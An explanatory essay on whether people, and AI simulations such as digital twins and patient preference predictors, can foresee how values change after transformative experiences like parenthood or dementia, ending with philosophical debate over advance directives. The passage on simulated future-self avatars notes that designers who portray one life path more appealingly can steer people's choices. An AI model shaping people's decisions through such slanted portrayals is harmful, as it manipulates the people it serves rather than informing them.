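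Researchers have also disagreed about whether people underestimate changes in their life satisfaction. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that a panel of Americans did. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, reanalysed the panel and agreed that the average amount of change, ignoring its direction, was larger than people had predicted (0.97 points instead of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 10). But only 36 per cent of people had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, people in their thirties, forties and fifties tended to expect too much improvement.

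The illusion also varies between cultures. In the four studies in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, but Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. The British participants also felt more distant from their past selves, which seems to explain much of the difference. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes later research in which Americans seemed particularly prone to the illusion.

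According to Silicon Canals, the 2026 paper *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compared 887 American adults' estimates of how much personality changes over a lifetime with data on 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans usually underestimated the net change. They were judging people in general, so overconfidence about their own futures can't fully explain the error.

People may be unable to foresee how their values will change even if the changes follow a common pattern. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a large study in which values shifted predictably with age. A forecaster who knew these patterns could correct a 25-year-old who expected to care about the same things at 60, but couldn't tell whether that person would be typical.

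### Asking someone who has already been through it

People could avoid some of these errors by asking someone who has had the experience. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, arranged speed dates between students. Before meeting a man, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Some women saw his photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. The women who had only the other woman's rating predicted more accurately, yet most participants believed the profile would be more useful.

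A second experiment had a similar result. People predicted their reactions to a classmate's assessment of them more accurately when they knew how someone else had felt after being assessed than when they saw the assessment in advance.

This supports the philosophers who replied to Paul that people can learn an experience's value without imagining what it is like. But a speed date lasts a few minutes and doesn't change a woman's values, and the women came from the same social network, so they probably had similar tastes. Parenthood might also change the person giving the report. If a mother tells a childless friend that having children was the best thing she ever did, she may be describing what the friend would enjoy, or what the friend would come to enjoy after becoming more like the mother.

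### Three ways to read a gap

A person's forecast may differ from their later rating for at least three reasons. They may have mispredicted what would happen or how they would feel. They may be using the scale differently, so that a 7 no longer means what it used to. Or their values may have changed. More than one of these can happen at once.

The woman deciding whether to have a child can illustrate the difference between a mistake and a change of values. Suppose she rates each life by how much closeness and how much independence it would give her. Today independence counts for 60 per cent of her rating and closeness for 40 per cent. She expects that parenthood would give her 10 out of 10 for closeness and 0 for independence, so she rates it at 4:

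0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

After having a child, she rates parenthood at 9. She might have been mistaken about the facts. Perhaps her parents look after the baby so often that her independence is an 8, and her old priorities give a rating of about 9:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8

Or life as a parent may be exactly as she expected, but closeness now counts for 90 per cent of her rating:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

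Her rating is 9 in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what her life was like and how much she cared about each part of it, before and after the birth.

A shift in how she uses the scale would look different. Suppose a year of broken sleep has lowered her standards, so she now gives a 9 to anything she would once have given a 4. She should then rate a childless life, which used to get a 6, at 9 or more, but she now gives it a 2. If she uses one scale for both lives, using it differently can raise or lower her ratings but can't reverse their order. So researchers can learn a lot by asking people to compare options instead of rating only the life they have.

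They would learn more by combining several kinds of data:

| What to collect before and after | If the person made a mistake | If the scale shifted | If values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of fixed descriptions of other people's lives | Little change | Ratings shift together | Ratings shift most where the affected values matter |
| Forecasts and records of daily life and mood | Life or mood differs from the forecast | They may match even though the overall rating differs | They may match even though the overall rating differs |
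| Choices between things the person cares about | Choices match the old priorities once the facts are known | Choices stay the same | Choices follow new priorities |

The fixed descriptions work only if people interpret them the same way both times, and someone who has become a parent may read a description of family life very differently. Choices can also change because people have learned something, even if their values are the same. Researchers could reduce that problem by giving people accurate information about the later life before recording their first choices. But if Paul is right, information can't replace the experience, so a later change of mind could still come from either learning or new values.

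Measuring people only afterwards is less useful because they may misremember. In one study of colostomies, in which surgeons divert the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, people whose operation had been reversed valued life with a colostomy less than current patients did. The former patients had lived both ways, but they may have forgotten how well they had coped, or their priorities may have changed again once they recovered. Ratings collected throughout the illness and after the reversal could help distinguish these explanations.

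## How well do AI systems predict what a particular person would want?

People often misjudge how a large change will affect them. An AI might do better if it had detailed information about a person and records of thousands of others. Researchers have tested this by having language models answer questions as particular people would, then comparing the answers with the people's own. Some published scores sound high, but they mean little unless we know what a simpler method would have scored.

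### Simulations built from long interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and their views on society. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and completed the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it survey questions.

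The 2024 version of the study reported a score of 85 per cent on the survey. As Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, this is a ratio. It divides how often the simulation matched a person's answers by how often the person gave the same answers two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the underlying figures:

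| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations had a relative score of 92 per cent (72.8 divided by 79.5). Someone who knew nothing about the individuals and always guessed the most common answer would score 75 per cent. A more informative measure is therefore how much of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency the simulations closed, which was two-thirds.

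Some of this success came from looking up facts in the interview transcripts. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still stated the answers to about one question in ten and allowed the answers to another four in ten to be inferred. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. This is a reasonable way to predict someone's answers today, but it doesn't show that the model could predict their answers if their life were different.

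The interviews also didn't help predict how much money people would share or risk in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations that used both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average choice in each game. The simulations tended to choose the most profitable option more consistently than people did. So a long interview seems to reveal more about the opinions people express than about what they do when something is at stake.

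### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about one real person to answer on their behalf. Peng and colleagues tested twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. An earlier test had reported a relative score of 88 per cent for these twins, but had not compared them with simulations based only on demographics. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or how they felt about companies using algorithms to hire staff.

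Each twin's score measured how close its answers were to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Simulations given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, which was not significantly different. The same language model averaged 0.734 when given no information about the person, and random answers averaged 0.629.

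The extra information was more useful for telling people apart. Across people, the twins' answers had a correlation of 0.20 with the real answers, compared with 0.15 for the demographic simulations. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation might give both a 3, while their twins might give a 3 and a 5. Both methods are off by one point per person, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control. A predictor like this could help identify which of two women was more likely to enjoy parenthood, but it couldn't reliably predict whether either would prefer it to a childless life, because that depends on the ratings themselves and not just their order.

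The twins were also too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality tests, where a model can get a low average error by staying near the population average. This would matter most for people with unusual values, for whom the average is a poor guide.

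Newer models may have partly fixed this. In Park and colleagues' latest results, simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the real person 73 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a simulation of nobody in particular. But Park and colleagues also asked different questions, mostly about standard political and social attitudes, and the simulations could draw on the person's answers to related questions. Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new topics, and found that switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the results. Preference extrapolation concerns lives that a person has never lived, so Peng and colleagues' less encouraging results are probably the better guide to it.

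### Predicting what incapacitated patients would choose

A patient preference predictor estimates which treatment a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one that would use surveys of people with similar demographics. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend their proposal for a language model trained on data about the individual patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaires. They have not finished building and testing one, but they cite a similar prototype by Starke and colleagues that used other machine-learning methods and was up to 70.6 per cent accurate.

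Starke and colleagues compared this figure with published estimates of how well human surrogates, often relatives, predict patients' choices, and concluded that the prototype did at least as well. The comparison is sensible for a hospital, because without the prototype a surrogate would often make the decision. But it doesn't show how much the prototype had learned about each patient. If 65 per cent of patients wanted a treatment, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time. Earp and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a predictor using only basic demographic data could be as accurate as surrogates.

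They are optimistic that personal data would improve on this, partly because of the interview study, whose accuracy they give as about 85 per cent. That figure is a ratio, so it can't be compared directly with 70.6 per cent. Even a 2026 model given only the interviews matched just 69.4 per cent of answers, on questions unrelated to choosing medical treatment.

Earp and colleagues give four reasons why it is hard to check whether any such prediction is right:

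- There may be no record of what the patient wanted or thought about the decision.
- The patient can no longer say what they would have chosen when they had capacity.
- If the patient dies or never regains capacity, nobody can ask them afterwards.
- If the patient recovers, their answer may differ from the one they would have given before, because the illness or treatment may have been a transformative experience.

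The last problem would remain even if every patient recovered. Suppose a predictor says that a man would refuse a ventilator, but his doctors use one anyway and he is later glad to be alive. The predictor may still have been right about what he wanted before he became ill. If it had said that he would accept the ventilator, his gladness wouldn't show that it was right either. The predictor's target is what he valued when he last had capacity, and his later approval is only indirect evidence of that. (Whether those earlier values should decide the matter, for example in dementia, is a separate question.)

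Earp and colleagues suggest two ways to test a predictor. Researchers can describe medical scenarios to healthy people, ask what they would want, and see whether the predictor or a relative guesses their answers more accurately. They can also study people who are about to lose capacity, and compare predictions based on earlier data with what the patients say shortly before losing it and after recovering. The second test could also show how often an illness changes people's answers. Earp and colleagues accept that neither test would prove what a particular incapacitated patient would have wanted.

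### When moral choices drift

A person who answers the same question differently two weeks later may have been careless or may have changed their mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. The analysis covered 404 people who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session.

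People changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to see which features of the patients mattered to that person. For some people the models stayed much the same, but for others they changed considerably.

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the choices. When they trained a separate model on each person's answers, error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and decision patterns were both unstable than for those whose answers and patterns were both stable. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, though that model was less accurate for all groups.

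Inconsistent people are, unsurprisingly, harder to predict. For the least stable group, the models trained on individuals also tended to become less accurate as more time passed since training. The rise in errors was clear when the researchers trained the models on the first, third or fourth session, and just short of statistical significance for the second. If these people had been equally careless throughout, the error rate would have been high but steady. Something about how they chose was changing, though it may have been their attention and not their values.

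Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Their choices alone don't show which. A model should follow the change only in the first case. Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. These changes happened within two weeks, in a study that didn't select people who were going through a major life change.

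### Meeting an AI version of one's future self

Some researchers have used AI to show people who they might become. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as going to medical school or becoming a currency trader. One group talked to an avatar with their aged face and cloned voice, which spoke as if it were them 30 years after choosing one of the options. A second group talked to an avatar for each option, and a third talked to those two avatars and one for a new option the AI had suggested. The conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes. A control group thought about the decision without an avatar.

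| Avatars met | Change in choice | With avatars | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Option B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Switched to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and a new option | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The last two differences were statistically significant, but the first two narrowly missed the usual threshold. Each group had only about 40 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

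The study shows that meeting a simulated future self can change what people say they will choose, but not that the simulations were accurate, which no one can check for 30 years. The designers instructed the AI to portray each option turning out well, to help people imagine the best realistic version of each path. They could instead have shown a contented doctor and a regretful trader. If people tend to choose whichever future the designer makes more appealing, the designer can determine their choice by how each future is portrayed. The results for single avatars are weak evidence that this can happen.

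*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment with 92 people, compared AI future selves that communicated by text, voice or a talking avatar. All three made people feel more connected to their future selves than a neutral chatbot did, with no significant difference between the three. The experiment measured feelings and motivation but not decisions. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, people in the control group came to feel more connected to their future selves by about as much as those who met an avatar. Thinking about the future may have been enough to produce that feeling.

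### A test that would fit the question

Nearly all of these tests ask an AI to predict the answers of someone who has not been transformed. A simulation could match every answer that a childless woman gives today and still fail to predict what she would say as a mother. Assuming that she would never change might even raise its score, because that assumption is usually right over two weeks. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) concludes that digital twins are least reliable for several kinds of question, including those whose answers depend on when in a person's life they are asked.

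A more relevant test would use people who have been through the same major change, such as having a first child:

1. Interview people before the change, ideally before they have decided to make it, and ask what they value and how they rate different lives.
2. Give the AI only this earlier information and tell it what change has since happened.
3. Have it predict how each person will answer the same questions five years later.
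4. Compare its predictions with the real answers and with the average answer of other people who made the same change.

The last comparison is essential. In a made-up example, four women rate life as a parent out of 10 before and after having a child, and other mothers rate it 8 on average.

| | Rating before | Rating after | Average for other mothers | AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
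| Woman B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Woman C | 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Woman D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average error** | **2** | | **1** | **0.5** |

Someone who assumed that the women's ratings would stay the same would be off by 2 points on average. Someone who knew only that they had become mothers could predict 8 for all of them and be off by 1 point. The AI is off by half a point, so it has learned something about how these particular women would change. If the AI had also been off by 1 point, the women could have learned as much from a survey of mothers.

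Researchers should also try adding the average change to each person's earlier rating. If mothers' ratings typically rise by 2 points, this method predicts 6, 7, 9 and 10, with an average error of 1.5. That is worse than the plain average does here, but the method could do better with real data. An AI should have to beat whichever simple method works best.

The test would need to allow for noise. People should answer twice before the change and twice after it, a couple of weeks apart each time, to show how much their answers vary when little has happened. The simulations should also answer twice. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8.1 per cent of the time. People simulated with one language model, using several common methods, switched 14.9 to 18.1 per cent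 of the time. An analyst who didn't know this could mistake the extra switching for a prediction that people would change their minds.

The researchers should record the AI's predictions before the later interviews take place, so that its training data can't include the results. They should also follow similar people who don't have children, since values change with age even in people who never become parents. Testing changes that few people choose, such as a sudden disability, would avoid relying only on people who wanted the change.

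### The closest studies so far

No published study seems to have done all of this, but several from 2026 have done parts of it. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a system called LifeMem. The researchers used 15 waves of interviews from a British panel and selected 100 people who had taken part in all of them. They gave a language model a record of each person's life events and repeatedly updated a small set of the model's parameters as new events happened. They then asked the model questions that the panel had answered in every wave.

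LifeMem reproduced the pattern of changes between waves better than a fixed demographic profile did. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, it reduced the discrepancy from 0.39 to 0.33 with one language model, from 0.36 to 0.34 with another, and from 0.35 to 0.31 with a third. It also did better than a version that used random life events, which suggests that a person's own history is informative. But the measure compares groups, so if 10 per cent of people changed from "agree" to "disagree", a system could get a perfect score even if it changed the answers of the wrong 10 per cent.

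In *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how well language models predict the effects of life events on personality. They invented 100 characters and had each model answer a personality questionnaire as every character, before and after an event such as marriage, unemployment or the birth of a child. They then compared the changes with research on real people. The 11 models they studied most closely got the direction of change right for 48 to 70 per cent of the combinations of event and trait, when guessing would get about half right. Every model tended to make characters more conscientious after retirement, although real people tend to become less so. Real parents tend to become less extraverted and less conscientious after a birth, and the models typically got the change in extraversion right but the change in conscientiousness wrong.

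The models also made different characters change in much the same way, with a spread three to four times narrower than in human samples. A predictor with this fault would be little more accurate than one that always predicted the average for people who made the same change, and it could be less accurate if it had the average wrong. But the characters were fictional, so the models had much less information than a real person's history would provide.

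Other researchers have predicted real people's later answers or lives. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested how well language models could predict Americans' survey answers in 2019 from the same people's answers from 1986 to 2011. Larger models did better, but accuracy improved more slowly than it did for most predictions of opinions and behaviour. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. The task covered respondents in general, so the results don't show how well the models would predict the answers of people who had been through a particular change.

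*LifeSentence*, by Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), describes a model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. It correctly predicted the type of a person's next major life event 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best conventional method. Its advantage was much larger in predicting the event together with the age at which it would happen (35.3 per cent against 15.0). But a model like this might predict that a woman will have a child without predicting how much she will value being a parent.

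People can also change through argument and reflection, which matters for schemes such as CEV. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built AI agents from the records of 498 South Koreans surveyed for a 2017 public deliberation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

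In separate experiments on other policy questions, Jang and colleagues ran debates among simulated citizens in groups of six. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides over three rounds. The groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion when the agents couldn't see what the others had said, so the debate itself seems to have had little effect on that balance. A one-line reminder of each agent's starting position sharply reduced how many changed sides. An AI that simulated someone's reflection in this way could report a change of mind that came more from the wording of its instructions than from the person.

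Researchers could run a better test with data they already have. The British and German panels have followed many people through births, illnesses and job losses, and LifeMem shows how to give a model their histories. Researchers would still need to compare each person's predicted answers with their real ones, and with the average for others who went through the same event.

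## Whose wants are they once the person has changed?

Even an AI that could predict exactly what someone would want after a transformative experience would need a reason to act on those later wants instead of the earlier ones. Doctors and families face a similar choice when a patient with dementia has written an advance directive (also called a living will), which sets out the treatment a person wants if they lose the capacity to decide. Philosophers have recently discussed this choice using the case of Mrs Black.

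The Canadian Jewish News describes Mrs Black as an 85-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who had lived in a care home for three years. She no longer recognised her family, but she enjoyed their visits, knew her nurse by name and loved singing along to Frank Sinatra. Her living will allowed only pain relief if an irreversible disease ever stopped her from recognising her family. When she developed a life-threatening illness that needed aggressive antibiotics, her son refused them on her behalf. Mrs Black is a composite of several residents whose cases the ethicist Marcia Sokolowski worked on in Ontario.

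In this account Mrs Black is happy, but she doesn't ask for treatment. Philosophers often add that she wants it, which sharpens the conflict. *Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia* (Cantor, Choi and Young, 2025) presents a similar invented patient who does ask. Lee, a former newspaper editor, refused in advance all life-saving treatment once she could no longer read and understand a newspaper. She now has pneumonia. When her doctors tell her that an antibiotic could save her, she says she wants to keep living, although she doesn't understand what pneumonia or an antibiotic is.

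### The case for the earlier self

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why we respect people's choices even when we think them unwise. The reason he prefers is that making their own choices lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Another possible reason is that people usually know their own interests best, but that wouldn't support Mrs Black's directive, because she wrote it about a condition she had never been in. Someone who cares about shaping their own life will also care how it ends, so Dworkin thinks that a competent person's decisions about their future care should still bind others after that person loses the capacity to make them. He calls this right "precedent autonomy".

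But people can change their minds. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and then, after an accident, pleads for one to survive. Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood if he is in his right mind, even if they expect him to be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident has left him temporarily deranged, and he will be appalled once he recovers, Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy, because he wasn't capable of changing his mind when he asked for it. A person with severe dementia has permanently lost that capacity, so in Dworkin's view their pleas don't cancel an earlier directive either.

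Dworkin admits that many people would be outraged if doctors let a patient die who was pleading to live. He accepts that there may be good reasons to treat such a patient, but thinks doing so would override the patient's autonomy.

Dworkin's argument may not apply to Mrs Black. Persad (2020) points out in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* that Dworkin was writing about severe dementia, while Mrs Black's is mid-stage and she can still communicate. Dworkin also requires an actual past decision about the patient's present circumstances. If a family infers from someone's active life that they wouldn't want to live with dementia, Dworkin treats the inference only as evidence about the person's best interests. An AI's prediction would have the same status, however accurate.

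American law largely follows Dworkin. Norman Cantor, who argues for upholding Lee's directive, writes that every American jurisdiction accepts precedent autonomy. He thinks Lee can't revoke her directive because she can no longer consider what makes life valuable to her. He also argues that if a patient like Lee had no directive and said she would rather die, doctors would probably give her the antibiotic anyway, so he sees no reason to give Lee's words more force when she says she wants to live. But a doctor could reasonably treat the two remarks differently, because Lee's wish to live fits the pleasure she takes in music and television, and a mistaken decision to let her die can't be reversed.

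### The case for the later self

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard advance directives that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, gives two main reasons. People often overestimate how bad illness and disability will be, and may refuse treatment for that reason. And by the time the directive applies, they may have forgotten the values behind it and come to care about other things.

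The argument about mistaken forecasts works only against directives that depend on a forecast. If Mrs Black refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, her happiness undermines that reason. But Lee refused treatment because she thought that living without being able to read would be undignified. She could have predicted that she would enjoy the radio and still have signed the same directive.

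Dresser's other argument also applies to Lee, because it concerns what matters to the patient now. In a 1986 article, Dresser wrote that a patient's interests depend on their physical and mental capacities, and that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely compromised minds. If so, Lee would lose her life under the directive for the sake of something that no longer matters to her.

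Walsh (2020), in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, uses Paul's account of transformative experience to defend the later self. Walsh argues that dementia transforms how people think and what they care about, and that the resulting preferences are legitimate and deserve moral weight. On this view, doctors have a good philosophical reason to hesitate before following directives like Mrs Black's.

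Persad replies that doctors' habits aren't good evidence of what is right, and that we can give the later preferences some weight while still giving the directive more. He also worries that if people couldn't rely on directives, someone who dreads dementia might choose assisted suicide earlier, while they still could. This is a serious drawback of Walsh's proposal, but it concerns policy and doesn't show which of Mrs Black's preferences is more truly hers.

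### Changing one's mind and losing a value

Both sides tend to ask which self should have authority in general. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, instead considers each value separately and asks whether the person is answerable for no longer holding it. People are answerable if they can still understand and appreciate why they once held the value, so that it makes sense to ask them why they changed their mind. Their new view then replaces the old one, even if they changed gradually without noticing. But if dementia has destroyed their understanding of the value, they never revised it, and Franklin-Hall thinks the value still helps determine what is good for them.

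He gives the example of Don, who wanted to remain a bachelor but now has a wife and child and finds his old outlook alien. Don can still see what appealed to him about life without a family, so his old wish no longer counts. Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, used to think it important to keep certain heirlooms in the family but now enjoys giving them to neighbours. If she can no longer understand why the heirlooms mattered, keeping them is still good for her in one way, and giving them away is good in another.

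The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that former values should count only once a person can no longer care about anything. Franklin-Hall replies that this would have odd results. At 85, Ms Bell still cares about other things, so the heirlooms would be irrelevant to her interests. If she stopped caring about anything at 88, they would become relevant again.

When old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall recommends imagining the person as she was just before her impairment and asking what she would want. This earlier self observes her present life, sympathises with her present priorities and knows that she is about to take her present self's place. Franklin-Hall doesn't claim to settle life-and-death cases, but the method could be tried on Mrs Black. After watching herself sing along to Sinatra, her earlier self might accept the antibiotics, or she might say that this is a pleasant life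 but not one she wants to live.

This is itself a preference extrapolation, and it makes the earlier self the judge. Franklin-Hall accepts that this may seem to favour her, but says that only someone without the impairment can consider both points of view. That is a good reason in severe dementia, but it wouldn't justify making the earlier self the judge of parenthood. A mother can usually remember and understand her childless life, while a childless woman, if Paul is right, can't know what motherhood is like.

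Some philosophers think Franklin-Hall asks too much of people with dementia. Carter argues in *Still There* that they can authentically change their values because they can still feel alienated from a value or at home with it. By that standard, Ms Bell's delight in giving things away may be enough to make generosity her own value, even if she can't say what she gave up for it.

### Is there a neutral fact about what she prefers?

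In *Whose Preferences?*, a commentary on Walsh, Paul agrees that dementia can be a transformative experience. Mrs Black preferred not to have treatment before the change but now prefers to have it. Paul says that no higher-order preference (a preference about her own preferences) can resolve the conflict. She concludes that there is "no temporally neutral fact about what the individual prefers", only facts about what the earlier and later selves each prefer, so Mrs Black's family may be unable to work out what she "really wants" even if they have overlooked nothing.

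Part of this is true of any change of mind. If a man preferred tea last year and prefers coffee now, which he prefers depends on the date. This isn't a problem, because his new preference has replaced the old one. Mrs Black's case is harder because people disagree about whether her new preferences have replaced her old ones. Dworkin could accept everything Paul says about Mrs Black's preferences and still follow the directive, since he thinks it binds doctors even when it contradicts what she wants now.

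Paul's claim about higher-order preferences is more distinctive, but it doesn't hold for every transformation. It depends on what the person wants to happen if their values change, and on whether that wish survives. Suppose that four people each refuse a treatment and later want it:

| Wish about changes in their own values, before | The same wish, after | Is the conflict resolved? |
|---|---|---|
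| "Follow my directive whatever I want later" | They can no longer consider the question | No |
| "Let me be who I am at that time" | They can no longer consider the question | They share no higher-order wish, but both selves support treatment |
| "Go by my values when the treatment is due" | The same | Yes, in favour of treatment |
| "Hold me to my old values" | "Go by my values when the treatment is due" | No |

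Paul is right about the first person, who resembles Mrs Black, but wrong about the third, whose higher-order wish stays the same and resolves the conflict. The fourth person shows that a conflict can remain even when someone still has wishes about how they change, because the transformation may have altered those wishes too. The exact wording of a wish also matters, because if both selves believed "go by what I value now", they would use the same words to support opposite choices.

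People differ in how strictly they want their earlier wishes followed. In a 1992 survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 39 per cent of dialysis patients wanted to give their surrogates no leeway to override their directives, while 31 per cent wanted to give complete leeway. An AI could ask people about this before they change, and for some of them the answer would resolve much of the conflict between their earlier and later wants.

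### Personal identity by degrees

Dworkin assumes that Mrs Black is the same person throughout. He says that if personal identity didn't survive severe dementia, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions, because the person who wrote the directive would be deciding for someone else.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters is psychological connection, which includes memories, intentions and traits of character. These connections vary in number and strength. If the earlier self's authority depends on them, that authority may also vary, so that a directive loses force as the patient becomes less connected to the person who wrote it. Franklin-Hall notes that his own view is compatible with discounting past values in this way.

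To use such a discount, someone would have to decide which connections matter most. Suppose that Mrs Black keeps 10 per cent of her memories and 90 per cent of her character, and that doctors will follow her directive only if her overall connection to her earlier self is at least 0.5. If memory counts for 80 per cent of the total, her connection is 0.26 and they treat her:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

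If character counts for 80 per cent, her connection is 0.74 and they withhold treatment:

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

Unless there is an independent reason for the weights and the threshold, this is an outcome picked by construction.

A weaker connection between the earlier and later selves doesn't always favour the later one. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of him as no longer existing. When he asks her in middle age to revoke it, she may feel that the young man no longer exists and that only he could have released her from the promise.

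The nobleman's promise concerns land, which people can control after their deaths by making a will, but Mrs Black's directive concerns a living patient. If that patient were a new person, it would seem wrong to let her die on a stranger's instructions. Persad disagrees, because he thinks that people keep rights over the bodies they have occupied. He argues that if dementia did create a new person, that person would have a weaker claim to decide what happens to the body.

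### Do people think that moral change makes someone different?

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients with one of three diseases to find out which changes make people seem different to those who know them. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, Alzheimer's disease affects memory and other abilities, and frontotemporal dementia often damages honesty, empathy and social behaviour. Respondents rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases had disrupted patients' daily lives about equally.

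Changes in moral traits were by far the best predictor of whether someone seemed different. With other symptoms held constant, a one standard deviation increase in moral change went with a 0.73 standard deviation increase in perceived identity change. The figure for language problems was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. But the same respondents rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband might also have judged his character more harshly.

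Whether people think someone is still the same person also seems to depend on whether a moral change is for the better or worse. Tobia had some people read that Phineas Gage became a worse person after a brain injury, and others that he became a better one. LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* reports that those who read about an improvement were more likely to think he was still the same person. If an AI's designers asked the public whether a simulated later self was "still her", the answers might therefore depend on whether people approved of the change.

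Participants may not have meant "same person" literally. In *One—but not the same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022) argue that the phrase has several uses in ordinary English, which makes results like these hard to interpret. Someone who says a friend isn't the same person since the divorce doesn't think the friend has ceased to exist.

Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, asked 1,445 Americans about cases like Mrs Black's. Participants imagined that they, their best friend or a stranger had developed Alzheimer's and then another illness, and now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before. These were the results when the person had first refused treatment but now seemed happy and wanted it:

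| Person with dementia | Participants who would treat | Participants who thought the "true self" remained |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 78% | 75% |
| Best friend | 77% | 70% |
| Participant | 59% | 51% |

People leaned towards overruling their own earlier wishes, and considerably more towards overruling someone else's. Part of this gap may reflect their own opinions about treatment. Everyone in the bottom row had favoured refusal, because participants chose their own earlier wish. The researchers assigned the stranger's wish at random, so many participants in the top row may have favoured treatment all along.

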